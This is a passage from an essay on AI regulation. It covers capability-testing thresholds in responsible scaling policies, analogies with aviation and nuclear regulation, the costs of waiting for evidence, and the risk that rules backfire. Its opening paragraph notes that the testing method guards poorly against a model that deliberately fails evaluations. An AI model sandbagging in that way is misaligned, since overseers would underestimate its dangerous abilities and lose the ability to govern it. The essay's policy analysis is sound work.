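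Careful testing can reduce part of this problem. One commenter on Christiano's post had helped draft the testing method in Anthropic's 2023 policy. That method counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, after training on similar tasks and with about $1,000 of computing per task. This makes testers less likely to underestimate an ability because they did not try hard enough, but it protects less against a model that deliberately fails.

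The largest obstacle to applying these findings to AI is that some of the feared harms have never happened. Nobody knows which minor AI failures, if any, lead to catastrophes, so a drop in everyday errors might indicate a lower risk of disaster or be unrelated to it. Even in the chemical industry, where injuries and chemical accidents had both occurred many times, a plant's injury rate did not reliably predict its chemical accidents.

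Other industries were also regulated before their engineering was settled. The United States made some aircraft certification compulsory in 1926, when aviation was young, and it licensed reactors while engineers still disagreed about emergency cooling. But aviation regulators learned from a long series of crashes, none of which threatened society as a whole. An AI regulator could learn from everyday errors in the same way, though not from repeated catastrophes. Nobody has measured what the early aviation and nuclear regimes achieved, so these examples show that an unsettled technology can be regulated, but not how well regulation works.

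### How much evidence to ask for

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes the view that governments should wait for better evidence before they regulate AI. It argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes that the first AI rules should produce evidence, for instance by making companies disclose more about their systems.

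The evidence from other industries strengthens that objection. Most of the rules that govern aviation, drugs and nuclear power have never passed a causal test, and for many of them no test was possible. A government that required a credible estimate first would have regulated almost nothing. Waiting is also a decision with consequences of its own, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose that a rule would cost $500 million a year and that AI errors do $5 billion of damage a year. The rule has a 40% chance of halving the damage, a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of raising it by a fifth. The expected yearly benefit is

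0.4 × $2.5 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion = $900 million

so the rule is worth trying, even though it will more likely than not fail to help. The figures are invented, and an opponent could choose others. But the argument should then be about the probabilities and costs, not about whether a study has reached statistical significance.

The 10% in that example is the chance that regulation backfires. Christiano suggests that if only Western countries paused large training runs while hardware production continued, development might move to countries with laxer rules, or catch up faster later because more hardware would be available. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a 2023 critique, argues that even the voluntary policies will do harm by default, and that developers should start from established risk management instead. Regulation can backfire in other industries too.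 Higher air fares may push travellers onto more dangerous roads, and patients can die waiting for a slow drug review.

Critics of regulation often cite the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the court ruling that stopped American reactor licensing for 18 months. Defenders can cite the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. These examples don't show how often regulation backfires, because people choose the ones that suit their argument. A critic who uses the failures to predict the effects of AI regulation would have to show that they outnumber the successes or resemble AI policy more closely.

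Timing makes the choice harder. Trout cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are uncertain, but hard to control by the time they are clear. A scaling policy is one attempt to avoid this problem, because it fixes in advance what a developer must do if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Christiano valued scaling policies partly for this reason, but he thought the risk was already large enough that a competent government would regulate immediately.

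The amount of evidence required for a policy should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An incident-reporting rule or a year of random audits is cheap, easy to repeal and likely to produce better data, so weak evidence is enough to justify trying it. A long international pause would cost far more and be hard to reverse, so it needs a stronger case. But if the pause is meant to prevent an irreversible accident, that case can't wait for accident statistics.
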